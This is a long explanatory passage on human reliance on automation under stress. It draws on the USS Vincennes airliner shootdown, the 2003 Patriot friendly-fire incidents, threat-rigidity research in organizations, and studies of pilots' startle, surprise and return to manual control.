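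Some of these memories probably formed after the launch. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. One crew member remembered that figure from when the aircraft was still flying, and Fogarty traced his memory to the fall. But memories formed after the launch can't explain everything, since Rogers testified that he had heard reports of a descent before he fired.

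The crew relied on one another's spoken reports instead of the Aegis displays, which correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the Aegis information alone.

At least one person, the air-warfare adviser, could easily have checked the aircraft's altitude, which was displayed on his console. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his review of the inquiry that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew. The tapes did not record what the adviser did at his console, so the evidence that he never looked is his own testimony.

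Altitude was harder for Rogers to check. The large screen he was watching could not show it, and he usually left the smaller readout to operators with more training in reading it. A single reading also doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. To tell, a person had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two while the ship was heeling over and a gun was firing.

The crew's mistake about the military code is the only one they made with a machine's output that resembles automation bias. The supervisor's indicator had detected a real signal, but he attributed it to the wrong aircraft. The main Aegis system, which matches each reply to a particular track, recorded only the code 6760 for the airliner. When the tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again, he too got only a civilian reply, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

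### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the mismatch between the tapes and the testimony. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the information to fit a scenario he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, he may have unconsciously rejected readings that did not fit an attack. Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

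The medical team arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and nobody had measured the crew's stress, so the team's explanation was made in hindsight. The tapes contain better signs of strain. A missile supervisor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, because the officer at the air-warfare console had not finished authorizing it. That officer kept pressing "engage" without choosing a weapon. Stress could explain his errors, but so could inexperience, because he had not completed his qualification for the post.

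Expectation can also distort judgement without stress. In October 1988, Richard Nisbett and other psychologists who testified to the House Armed Services Committee drew on research showing that people tend to see what they expect to see. Such effects are usually strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, and an altitude shown in digits is not, so the error may have had a simpler cause.

Fogarty offered a possible explanation for the reported descent. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, and others may have heard it as altitude, or he may have confused the two on his screen. The numbers make this plausible. In the last half minute, the distance fell from about 12 miles to 10, while the altitude was between 12,000 and 13,000 feet. Someone who mistook miles for thousands of feet would think the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet for every mile it flew, which is the rate Crist gives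 for the reported descent. The coordinator remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

Rogers proposed a different source of error, a reused track number. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, called it 4131. At 10:18 the computers kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British warship's data link gave 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. The tapes show that an operator on Vincennes called up the old number for five seconds at about 10:22. He would have seen an aircraft flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

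Two details fit this explanation. Crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385. The operator who remembered it at 12,000 feet, when it was at 8,400, also remembered it descending soon afterwards. Anyone who read 11,900 feet under the old number and about 9,000 under the new one would also conclude that it was descending. But the tapes record a different operator making the mistake, and 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, before the coordinator's last calls. The mix-up could explain those calls only if he was repeating what he had heard earlier.

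Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because two aircraft had never shared a number at the same time, but an operator could still confuse them by typing an outdated number. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway compared the taped data statistically with witnesses' recollections and concluded that the results supported Rogers. She argued that the failure to tell two aircraft apart mattered most, and that stress mattered less than investigators had thought. She attributed that failure mainly to a lack of negative feedback, meaning signals that correct a system when it drifts, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

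These explanations are compatible. An officer who hears miles as feet, or reads the wrong aircraft's altitude, gets a figure that should puzzle him, but if he already believes that an F-14 is attacking, he sees no reason to check it.

### The team and its captain

Rogers had rearranged his control room for the Gulf, moving his best air-warfare officer from the console to a seat beside him as his adviser and giving the console to a less experienced officer. The adviser also had to talk to the regional command by radio, which Fogarty thought had made it harder for him to assess the aircraft independently. So many people used the internal voice circuit that it was hard to get information across.

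The coordinator thought the new officer at the console was weak and began to take the lead. He told the investigators that he used every gap on the circuit to keep the command team aware of the aircraft, in case the gunboats distracted them. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Crist thought the new arrangement had removed a second check on the coordinator's reports. The busy co-pilots in Skitka's study had also added almost no checking, but on Vincennes the coordinator seemed to have several witnesses, because three other crew members supported his belief that the aircraft was descending.

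Such agreement is evidence only if the witnesses reached their views separately. Suppose an officer thinks an attacker and an airliner are equally likely. A colleague who reads the display properly might report a descent in 60 per cent of attacks and 6 per cent of airline flights, so his report would make an attack ten times as likely as an airliner. But if the colleague expects an attack and would report a descent 60 per cent of the time in either case, his report does not change the odds. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether the other three had reached their conclusions independently.

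Senior officers disagreed about how much the reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought that the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, arguing that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile anyway and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. The timing could support either view. The coordinator testified that he had called out a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. According to the tapes, the aircraft was about 11.5 miles away when Rogers turned the key, so if the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his first call came too late to matter. Crowe placed that call earlier, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away.

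The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions in the field, considers Rogers's decision to fire reasonable given what he had been told. His team had reported a fighter that was ignoring warnings and diving towards a ship already in combat. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from learning of the aircraft to deciding, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. That focus might have been sensible if his team's reports had been sound. Klein's argument largely clears Rogers of bad judgement at the last moment, but it doesn't explain why his team gave him false information.

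David Carlson, who commanded Sides, blamed Rogers's aggressiveness in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989. Vincennes did enter Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, which supports Carlson's view. The Department of Defense removed this fact from the censored report it released in 1988 and included it in a fuller version that it declassified later. However, Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the gunboats turned towards him, and he let the aircraft fly about eight miles closer than the distance at which his ship had proposed to fire. Aggressiveness could explain why the ship was in a gun battle with little time to spare, but not why several people believed that a climbing aircraft was descending.

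### The view from USS Sides

The crew of Sides watched the same aircraft and are the closest thing to a comparison group. They saw it climbing and sending a civilian code, and two of them concluded it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. An observer in their control room described growing excitement and people yelling that it was a commercial aircraft. Carlson decided it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

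The crew of Sides had heard Vincennes confidently report an F-14, but not all of them identified the aircraft as one. They had the correct information and could read it, even though their combat system was less advanced.

But Sides was not firing at gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Carlson's reasons included how far from his ship the aircraft would pass, how poorly suited F-14s were to attacking ships, the lack of radar signals from the aircraft, and the fact that earlier flights had been harmless. Most of those reasons would have applied to a fighter too, so he may have judged the danger without recognizing an airliner. The officer in charge of tactics on Sides could not remember hearing about pilgrims.

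People on Sides also misremembered numbers. The same officer recalled the airliner at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots as it left Bandar Abbas, but the tapes show about 2,500 feet and 232 knots a minute after detection. Investigators would expect errors like these from witnesses to any disaster, so only some of the false altitudes on Vincennes can count as evidence of how combat affects perception.

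The crew of Vincennes handled another aircraft, a patrol plane, correctly during the battle. They challenged it at 10:18, and its crew replied that they were on a search mission and would keep away. Even under fire, the Vincennes crew could still weigh evidence about an aircraft, at least when its pilot answered them.

### Patriot: the machine's mistake

In the Iraq war of 2003, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles. Unlike Aegis on Vincennes, Patriot's software used features such as speed and flight path to sort radar tracks into types of threat. It could recommend a launch or, in automatic mode, carry one out.

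The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals, and showed it coming towards the battery. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide.

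The crew made one check, challenging the Tornado's transponder, but received no reply. The board thought the device had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. According to the board, the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might use. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

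The board concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But for a crew who believed the warning, waiting was the riskiest way to check it, because a real missile would have been seconds from their radar. It is therefore doubtful whether the crew's error counts as over-reliance.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Army of None* (2018), by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, describes an officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" while she considered the threat. The system was in automatic mode and fired immediately. If that account is right, the crew relied on the machine more than they intended, much as the captain of China Airlines Flight 006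 left the autopilot in control while he worried about an engine.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that its operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. The task force thought this design suited a heavy missile attack, in which people could not keep up. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. That many flights and units could produce several million observations of aircraft, so a mistake that the software makes once in a million observations would probably happen several times.

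The same arithmetic affects how far a crew should believe an alarm. The task force counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Including the two friendly aircraft, there were 11 engagements, 18 per cent of them against friendly aircraft. Alarms for anti-radiation missiles were even less credible because Iraq's air force did not fly during the war, though the crew could hardly have been sure of that on the war's fourth day. A crew trained to regard the classification as nearly always right had no reason to make this calculation. The task force recommended giving operators more control over the system and changing the software, displays and training to match.

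### How much of this was stress?

The two cases would score in opposite ways in an experiment that counted how often people followed the machine. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, which counts as high reliance. The Vincennes crew's account of the airliner's altitude disagreed with an accurate display, which counts as low reliance. Advice to trust machines more in an emergency might therefore have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, and advice to trust them less might have done the reverse.

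The Vincennes case is good evidence that trained people can leave an accurate display unchecked while they are busy, hurried and under threat. It can't show which pressure caused the error, because the gun battle raised the workload and the danger together while the aircraft came about six miles closer every minute. The belief that Iran might attack that weekend also predated the battle. A calm crew with the same warnings, timetable and stray military code might also have called the aircraft an F-14, though with a quieter room and more time somebody would probably have read the altitude again.

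The Patriot case is stronger evidence about time pressure, because a minute was too short for the crew to see the mistake from the Tornado's course. It is weak evidence that stress increases reliance. Training and the system's automatic operation had already made it normal for crews to follow the software before anyone felt threatened, and nobody has shown that the same crews would have questioned the classification in a calm exercise.

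Both cases are also known because they ended in deaths. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, 125 of them Iranian military, and investigators have not studied how carefully those crews checked their displays. Some may have made the same mistakes without consequences because the aircraft turned away. Fogarty recommended that the Navy study stress on modern warships. The research programme that followed used simulated encounters, in which researchers can vary the pressure without changing the aircraft or the displays.

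## Threat-rigidity: how organizations under threat centralize and consult fewer sources

The crew of Vincennes kept calling the airliner an F-14 after it had answered a second challenge with a civilian code. *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010) describes a company command in Iraq that similarly clung to its first guess. The command mistook a large ambush for a small hit-and-run attack, interpreted conflicting reports to fit that idea, and ordered a reaction force to drive straight into the ambush. It also turned down useful help from its battalion because, according to Kamphuis, it was driven to stay in control.

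The threat-rigidity thesis, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton published in 1981, is one explanation for both mistakes. They proposed that individuals, groups and organizations respond to threat by using less information, leaving decisions to fewer people and falling back on familiar behaviour.

### The steps of the thesis

Amabile and Conti (1999) explain in *Changes in the work environment for creativity* that a threat in this theory has to be perceived. A firm that doesn't know it is about to fail is therefore not under threat.

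Under threat, people attend to less information, use fewer channels, consider fewer alternatives and rely on what they already believe. Decisions are also made by fewer people, higher in the organization. Both changes make the organization more likely to fall back on the response it has learned best.

That response is more likely to help when the threat is familiar. Suppose the payments company stopped a fraud last year by freezing every transfer to a new payee. If the same criminals return with the same method, a quick order from one manager to freeze those transfers again is probably right. If they have taken over the accounts of long-standing payees, the order won't stop them, and the clerk who has noticed the difference is now less likely to be heard. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, stresses that Staw and colleagues thought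 rigidity could save an organization as well as destroy it.

Staw and colleagues predicted that groups would unite behind their leaders only if they blamed the threat on something outside and believed they could beat it. They predicted less unity, more dissent and looser control in groups that blamed their own organization or expected to lose. If the payments staff think their managers' carelessness let the criminals in, they may question orders more than usual, and perhaps also the program those managers bought.

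The threat-rigidity thesis may help explain groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for close-knit groups agreeing on bad decisions. All of Janis's cases involved an external threat, so threat may have started the trouble that he blamed on the groups' closeness. But Staw and colleagues built their argument by reviewing earlier work, and much of their evidence on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. The step from individuals to organizations is the weakest part. Fear may narrow a person's attention, but a company takes in less information only when its managers do things like cancel meetings or stop reading reports, and they might do that for other reasons, such as lack of time.

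### Do leaders under stress listen less?

Earlier studies of small groups had produced conflicting results. Lanzetta (1955) found that four-person groups under stress asked for opinions more and competed less for leadership, while Hamblin (1958) found that groups under stress accepted more of their leader's suggestions. Driskell and Salas tested the two possibilities against each other in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991).

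The participants were 78 men at a US Navy technical school. Each sat alone and met a partner over closed-circuit television. The partner was an actor on videotape, presented as either a lieutenant, who outranked the participant, or a seaman, whom the participant outranked. Men in the stress conditions were told that a little tear gas would enter the room while they worked, and that only their own final answers would count towards the team's score. No gas was released.

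For each of 25 slides, the men judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw the partner's answer, and answered again. The partner disagreed on most slides. The table shows how often the men then switched to the partner's answer.

| | No stress | Tear-gas threat |
|---|---|---|
| Partner of higher rank | 43.0% | 58.9% |
| Partner of lower rank | 26.7% | 40.5% |

Under threat, the men who outranked their partner switched more often, and the increase was about as large as it was for the men of lower rank. If stress centralized authority, the higher-ranking men should have switched less often. Driskell and Salas suggest that people under stress want to compare their judgements with someone else's, or to share responsibility for a mistake.

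In Driskell and Salas's experiment, the slides had no right answer, so the men lost nothing by switching answers, and their partner was their only other source. Driskell and Salas accept that the leader of a large organization, with many sources, might still centralize and rely on a few trusted subordinates. In McGuire and Bernkopf's similar experiment with an AI partner, stress had no overall effect on switching, but the two experiments used stressors and tasks too different to show that people under stress treat human and machine advice differently.

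### Teams expecting to run short of oxygen

Kamphuis points out that judging checkerboards requires no real teamwork. Management simulations do require it, but they give researchers less control over what happens. Gladstein and Reilly used a simulation called Tycoon in their 1985 study, which Kamphuis cites as support for the claim that threat restricts information. He cites a 1989 study by Argote and colleagues for the claim that threat centralizes control.

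He designed his own experiment to combine teamwork with control. Teams of three civilians planned how to evacuate a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, another handled logistics, and the third led the team. They received messages on their computers about rebels, snow, broken vehicles and family news, and each member had information the others needed.

All 26 teams did the same task, but 13 believed they were in a study of performance at high altitude. They worked in a climate chamber and were told that the oxygen might fall to the level found at 6,000 metres, though it never changed. A physician warned them that they might vomit, faint or have heart palpitations.

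| Measure | Teams under threat | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant but easily missed messages opened | Fewer | 0.72 |
| Sense of having an overview | Weaker | 1.03 |
| Leader's control over the team | Greater | 1.17 |
| Leader's willingness to involve others | Lower | 0.76 |
| Discussion by e-mail | Less | 1.05 |
| Passing information to the member who needed it | Less | 0.90 |
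| Forwarding messages that a colleague had missed | Less | 0.71 |
| Errors in the evacuation plan | More | 2.06 |

These results fit the thesis on both information and control, but the evidence is uneven. The differences in opened messages, willingness to involve others and forwarding are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The difference in errors is the largest and most reliable, but it may not result from consulting less information, since frightened people may plan badly even with all the information in front of them.

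Kamphuis then ran the evacuation task with 58 teams of Dutch officer cadets. Some teams first had training in which they discussed who knew what and how to combine that knowledge. Threat harmed coordination only in the teams without this training, which suggests that preparation can offset the tendency toward rigidity.

Kamphuis's leaders became less open to others under threat, while Driskell and Salas's higher-ranking men became more open. Group size and task difficulty could matter. The Navy men also saw their partner's answer whether they wanted it or not, whereas Kamphuis's teams had to open messages and write to one another. Threat may make people seek less advice but accept more of the advice that reaches them unasked. That reading fits the students in Boussemart's missile-planning experiment, some of whom realized too late that they should have asked the automation for a new plan.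 However, it rests on comparing very different experiments, none of which was designed to test it.

### Managers in a financial crisis and a pandemic

Laboratory teams work together for an hour or so. Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis studied companies instead. Their paper, *Tightening the leash after a threat*, covers more than 20,000 managers in 980 organizations across 36 countries around the 2008 financial crisis. Directive leadership, in which managers give orders and expect people to follow them, rose significantly.

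Korn Ferry's *Reflections on pandemic leadership* describes similar work by the consultancy and the University of Groningen. That work found that directive leadership rose around the UK's Brexit referendum, but participative leadership, in which managers involve their staff in decisions, did not change. A later study by the same partners, of almost 27,000 managers in 48 countries, found that directive leadership rose during the first COVID-19 lockdown.

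The Brexit result weakens these surveys as evidence that threatened managers consult fewer people. A manager can give more orders and still consult as many people beforehand. Lockdown also sent many employees home, where they may have needed more explicit instructions whether or not anyone felt threatened.

Interviews with hospital managers give more direct evidence about the flow of information. In *Managers’ experiences in leading healthcare workers in hospital departments during a pandemic*, they described top management as more authoritarian and harder to discuss things with, though several welcomed the clear orders. They also received too much information, sometimes in several e-mails a day. "Restriction of information" therefore describes only part of their experience, because less information was travelling up the hierarchy while more was travelling down.

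Timing seems to matter too. *Healthcare organizations in crisis context*, a review of how hospitals and other providers make decisions, links severe crises and early stages to centralization, and milder crises and later stages to decentralization. *Managers’ Experience of the Response of the Health System*, a study of inpatient care for older people, found that a central team decided matters such as patient transfers and left much of the rest to managers close to the wards. The interviewees considered this mix of central and local control a reason for their success, though they were not impartial, since they were judging their own response.

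Four decades of research have not settled when threat causes rigidity. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, found that researchers often neglect the theory's assumptions and core arguments, and asked for clearer accounts of which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

### Organizations that hand authority to the expert

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study "high-reliability organizations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. A carrier formally has a strict hierarchy, but the researchers reported that when the pace of flying rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. They also reported that even a junior sailor on the flight deck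 could halt operations on seeing a hazard.

This is the opposite of constricted control, and it makes sense if people low in the hierarchy have the necessary knowledge. *Healthcare organizations in crisis context* cites the same argument about the pandemic, when ward staff often knew things that senior managers did not.

The carriers don't refute the thesis, because their crews train constantly and the researchers chose them for their safety record. A study of successful organizations can't show how many others handed authority to their experts and had accidents anyway. Crews on a busy flight deck also face danger every day, so it is more familiar to them than a sudden attack is to a company. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick and Turoff, 2009) treats high-reliability principles and crew resource management, which teaches flight crews to use everyone's knowledge, as ways to reduce rigidity.

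The two views may be compatible. If threatened organizations fall back on what they have learned best, a crew that has practised listening to the junior sailor may still do so in an emergency. Kamphuis's results with trained cadets are consistent with this. He also warns that an organization that normally decentralizes decisions can be worse off than a traditional one if threat pushes it back into a hierarchy, because authority then returns to people who no longer have the knowledge to use it.

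### What follows for automated advice

A manager who takes back decisions from staff but lacks their knowledge needs a quick summary of the situation, and a decision aid supplies one. This is the simplest way threat-rigidity can increase reliance on automated advice. Reliance can rise even if nobody trusts the machine more, because fewer people are in a position to contradict it.

Suppose a program is wrong in a share e of cases, and each independent source that a manager consults has a chance d of exposing the mistake. With n sources, the share of all cases in which a wrong recommendation goes unchallenged is

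e × (1 − d)ⁿ

If the program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and each source has an even chance of exposing a mistake, about 0.6 wrong recommendations per 100 cases go unchallenged when the manager consults four sources, and 5 when the manager consults one. Eight times as many errors get through, even though the program is just as accurate and the manager thinks no better of it.

This only works if the sources are independent. If the fraud analyst only reads the program's score aloud, dropping her from the meeting loses nothing. Similarly, the extra people speaking up on Vincennes added little if they were repeating the coordinator. Consulting fewer people also removes mistaken objections, so it can improve decisions when the program is much better than the people who would have overruled it.

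Threat could also harden whichever view a group forms first. Across three studies, *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports that group members who felt threatened rather than challenged by a disagreement held on more firmly to their initial views and processed information with more bias. A group that starts a meeting with a program's recommendation may therefore defend it, but the same rigidity would make people resist the program if they had already made up their minds.

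Habit could make a threatened organization rely on automated advice either more or less. A company that has followed its fraud program for five years would probably keep following it in a crisis, while one that installed it last month would probably do without it. Clark Gilbert's research on how firms adapt, summarized in ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, found that seeing a change as a threat made firms more willing to move money but more attached to their routines. A threatened company might therefore buy a new program quickly but keep its old procedure for checking it, even if that procedure can't catch the new program's mistakes.

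Applying these findings to automated advice is inference, because none of the studies tested it. Driskell and Salas gave participants a human partner, Kamphuis gave teams messages from people, and the surveys recorded how managers led. Kamphuis's evacuation task could be adapted to test how teams under threat use a machine's advice, because the software already logs which messages each person opens. Researchers could add a route planner that is sometimes wrong and see whether teams under threat open fewer of the messages that contradict it than other teams do.

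## Startle, surprise and taking over when the automation fails

An organization in a crisis may rely on a familiar program that then stops working. Suppose the payments reviewer's screen stops showing recommendations while four hundred transfers are waiting. She has to notice the change, work out what it means, and judge transfers herself after hours of accepting the program's answers. Researchers call it a return to manual control when a person takes over a task from automation, usually because the automation failed. Much of the research on the first moments of a takeover concerns pilots.

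### Startle and surprise

Startle is a fast defensive reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as an explosion. Within about a tenth of a second, a reflex makes the eyes blink, the shoulders rise and the elbows bend. If the threat continues, a stress response follows. Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected.

Startle and surprise can occur separately. Lightning may startle a pilot who has read a forecast of thunderstorms, but it should hardly surprise her. A fuel gauge that reads lower than it should may surprise her without startling her. An autopilot that suddenly disconnects can do both, according to an article by Inside Science.

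Surprise appears more often than startle in aviation incident reports. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, a search of a US database of these reports from 1994 to 2013 found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. The people who write the reports choose their own words, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often each happens.

### Why it is hard to change one's mind

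Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, combine earlier theories into a model of startle and surprise. They assume that a pilot understands a situation through a "frame", which is a story, map or plan that links separate facts and gives them meaning. A pilot whose frame is "we are cruising normally" expects a steady speed and altitude, and knows which instruments to read and what to do next.

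Surprise begins when a pilot notices a cue that contradicts her frame. She can miss a faint cue if it seems unlikely within the frame. When she does notice the mismatch, she tries to explain it. She may decide that the cue is false and keep her frame, or accept the cue and add a detail to the frame. If the cue is accurate and the frame is fundamentally wrong, she has to replace the frame, which Landman and colleagues call reframing.

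People tend to avoid reframing, perhaps because it takes effort. West Caribbean Airways Flight 708 crashed in 2005 after it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the captain seems to have decided that the engines had failed, and he raised it even though the first officer told him twice that they were in a stall.

A pilot without a frame that fits the situation reacts to one cue after another instead of thinking ahead. According to the model, stress makes it harder to find a new frame, because its effects on working memory and attention leave the pilot less able to compare explanations or see how several readings fit together. People under stress also prefer simple, familiar solutions, such as following a protocol or an authority figure, and neglect information showing that these are inappropriate.

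The model is based on other people's findings and doesn't include sizes for these effects. Along with stress, it lists tiredness and confusing displays as things that can block reframing. Landman's doctoral thesis, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (2019), describes experiments in a simulator and in a real aircraft that misled participants about which way they were banking. When asked to level the wings, some misread the artificial horizon because of their expectations and steered the wrong way. They made these errors too quickly for Landman to blame startle or surprise. A wrong frame can therefore cause errors in someone who is not under much stress, which fits the doubts about how much stress explains the false altitude reports on Vincennes.

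### Pilots who did not see it coming

In simulators, pilots do worse when familiar emergencies come without warning. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) compared expected and unexpected events such as stalls and wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. According to Landman and colleagues' summary, pilots took longer to respond to the unexpected events, and a few took exceptionally long. They also had difficulty recognizing an unexpected wind shear and responding to it correctly. Schroeder and colleagues misled pilots about what was coming and then gave them a stall. Of these pilots, 78 per cent made errors in the recovery, although they had practised it many times. But Schroeder and colleagues had no comparison group that expected the stall, and Casner and colleagues did not report checking whether their pilots were surprised.

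Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, filled both gaps. Twenty airline pilots, with nearly 7,000 flight hours on average, practised recovering from stalls in a moving simulator. Each then faced the same stall twice, once after a warning from the researchers and once by surprise. In the surprise test, the pilot believed the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions, and he was looking away from the displays to rate how sick he felt.

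| | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.02 seconds | 4.12 seconds |

Part of the two-second delay probably comes from looking away from the displays. The order of actions is better evidence of mental disruption than the delay is, because a pilot who looks back late can still begin by lowering the nose. All the pilots recovered safely, and surprise did not significantly increase their reported anxiety. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a mismatch disrupts a well-known procedure, but it doesn't test whether stress makes the disruption worse.

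Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, found the opposite pattern with a different measure. Twenty-six pilots flew eight simulated scenarios while listening to digits and pressing a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Their answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect after the researchers controlled for startle and for differences between pilots and scenarios.

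A delay of 49 milliseconds is small compared with the delay caused by the work of flying. An engine failure, which pilots had to counter with the controls, slowed their answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off. After a lightning strike or the loss of the main display, which required no correction, their answer times soon recovered. Startle seems to matter mostly for a few seconds, but the extra work an event creates can last much longer. Chen and colleagues suspect that their surprising events were too simple to require much reframing, and that real emergencies would be more startling than simulated ones.

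### What an operator loses while the machine works

None of these simulated emergencies required pilots to take over from automation that had been doing their job for hours. An operator who has left a task to a machine may have lost three things by the time the machine fails.

When the automation fails, a person who has been accepting its recommendations may have lost track of the current situation. A payments reviewer who has judged two hundred transfers herself may have noticed that the suspicious ones go to the same bank, but a reviewer who accepted two hundred recommendations probably hasn't.

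A pilot who takes over when the automation fails may also be out of practice, though some skills last better than others. Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument reading remained mostly intact despite long use of automation. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

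The third loss is readiness. A driver whose car steers itself may be holding a phone, and a controller who has watched an uneventful screen for an hour may be thinking about something else. They might understand the situation and have the skill to handle it, and still need time to start.

These losses should grow with the degree of automation, which is how much of the work the machine does, from collecting information to acting on it. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but that people understand the situation less well and perform worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

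Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested it in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and dealt with faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. A control group worked by hand throughout. The other students had one of three aids. The simplest diagnosed each fault, another also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the repair itself once the student had confirmed its diagnosis. These students worked by hand for a first 40-minute block, used their aid for three blocks, and then worked by hand again.

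The aids raised the rate of correct diagnoses to about 100 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in the control group. Students with the most automated aid diagnosed faults fastest, in 20.9 seconds instead of about 28.

This benefit was much larger than the harm from returning to manual control. All three groups diagnosed faults as accurately in the last block as in the first, and did so faster. The only sign of lost skill was in keeping the oxygen level within its limits. Students with the two simpler aids had improved at this by the last block, but students with the most automated aid had got slightly worse. These students had practised diagnosing faults, even if only by checking the aid's answers, but the machine had done the controlling for them.

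These students returned to manual control at the start of a new block, after a short break. No alarm startled them, and no fault was in progress when the aid was removed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of lost practice than about losing track of the system's state or being unready to take over.

At the end of the fourth block, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it, and the share ranged from 36 to 50 per cent across the aids, with no significant difference. In the control group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid.

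Manzey and colleagues call this "looking without seeing". Their second experiment led them to treat it as a third source of commission errors, in addition to the two that Skitka distinguished. Checks alone therefore don't prove that an operator is supervising the automation, because she can open every gauge and still not understand the situation when she has to take over.

### When the person is already busy

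Returning to manual control may be harder for someone who was already struggling before the automation failed. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. For the other half, it found conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the automation missed six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and fix themselves.

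Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict that the automation missed.

This figure comes from a model of the odds. If a student normally resolves 80 out of 100 missed conflicts, the odds are 4 to 1. A one-point rise in workload would reduce the odds to 4 / 1.75, or about 2.3 to 1, so the student would resolve about 70 out of 100. After a two-point rise, the student would resolve about 57.

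Students did worse when they were busier than usual, but those who were busier on average than other students did no worse overall. A rise in fatigue also made students less likely to resolve a missed conflict, by a factor of 1.40.

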